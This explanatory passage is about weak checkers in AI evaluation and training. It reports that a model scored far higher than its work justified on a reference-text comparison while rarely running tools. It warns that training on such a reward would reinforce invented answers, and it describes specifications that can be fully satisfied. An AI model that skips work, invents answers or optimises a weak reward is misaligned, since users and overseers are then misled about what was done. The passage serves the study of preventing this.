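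A weak checker can also reward a system that skips the work. In Gurram's 2026 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely ran a tool, yet a simple comparison with reference texts gave it a far higher score than its work justified. Nothing suggests that the model was trained on this comparison, but if a developer had used it as the training reward, training would have reinforced many of the invented answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. An invoice total has this property, because a correct total can't be improved. Reviewers' opinions of a research proposal lack it, because a model trained to raise their scores could keep polishing the presentation without making the research any more likely to succeed.
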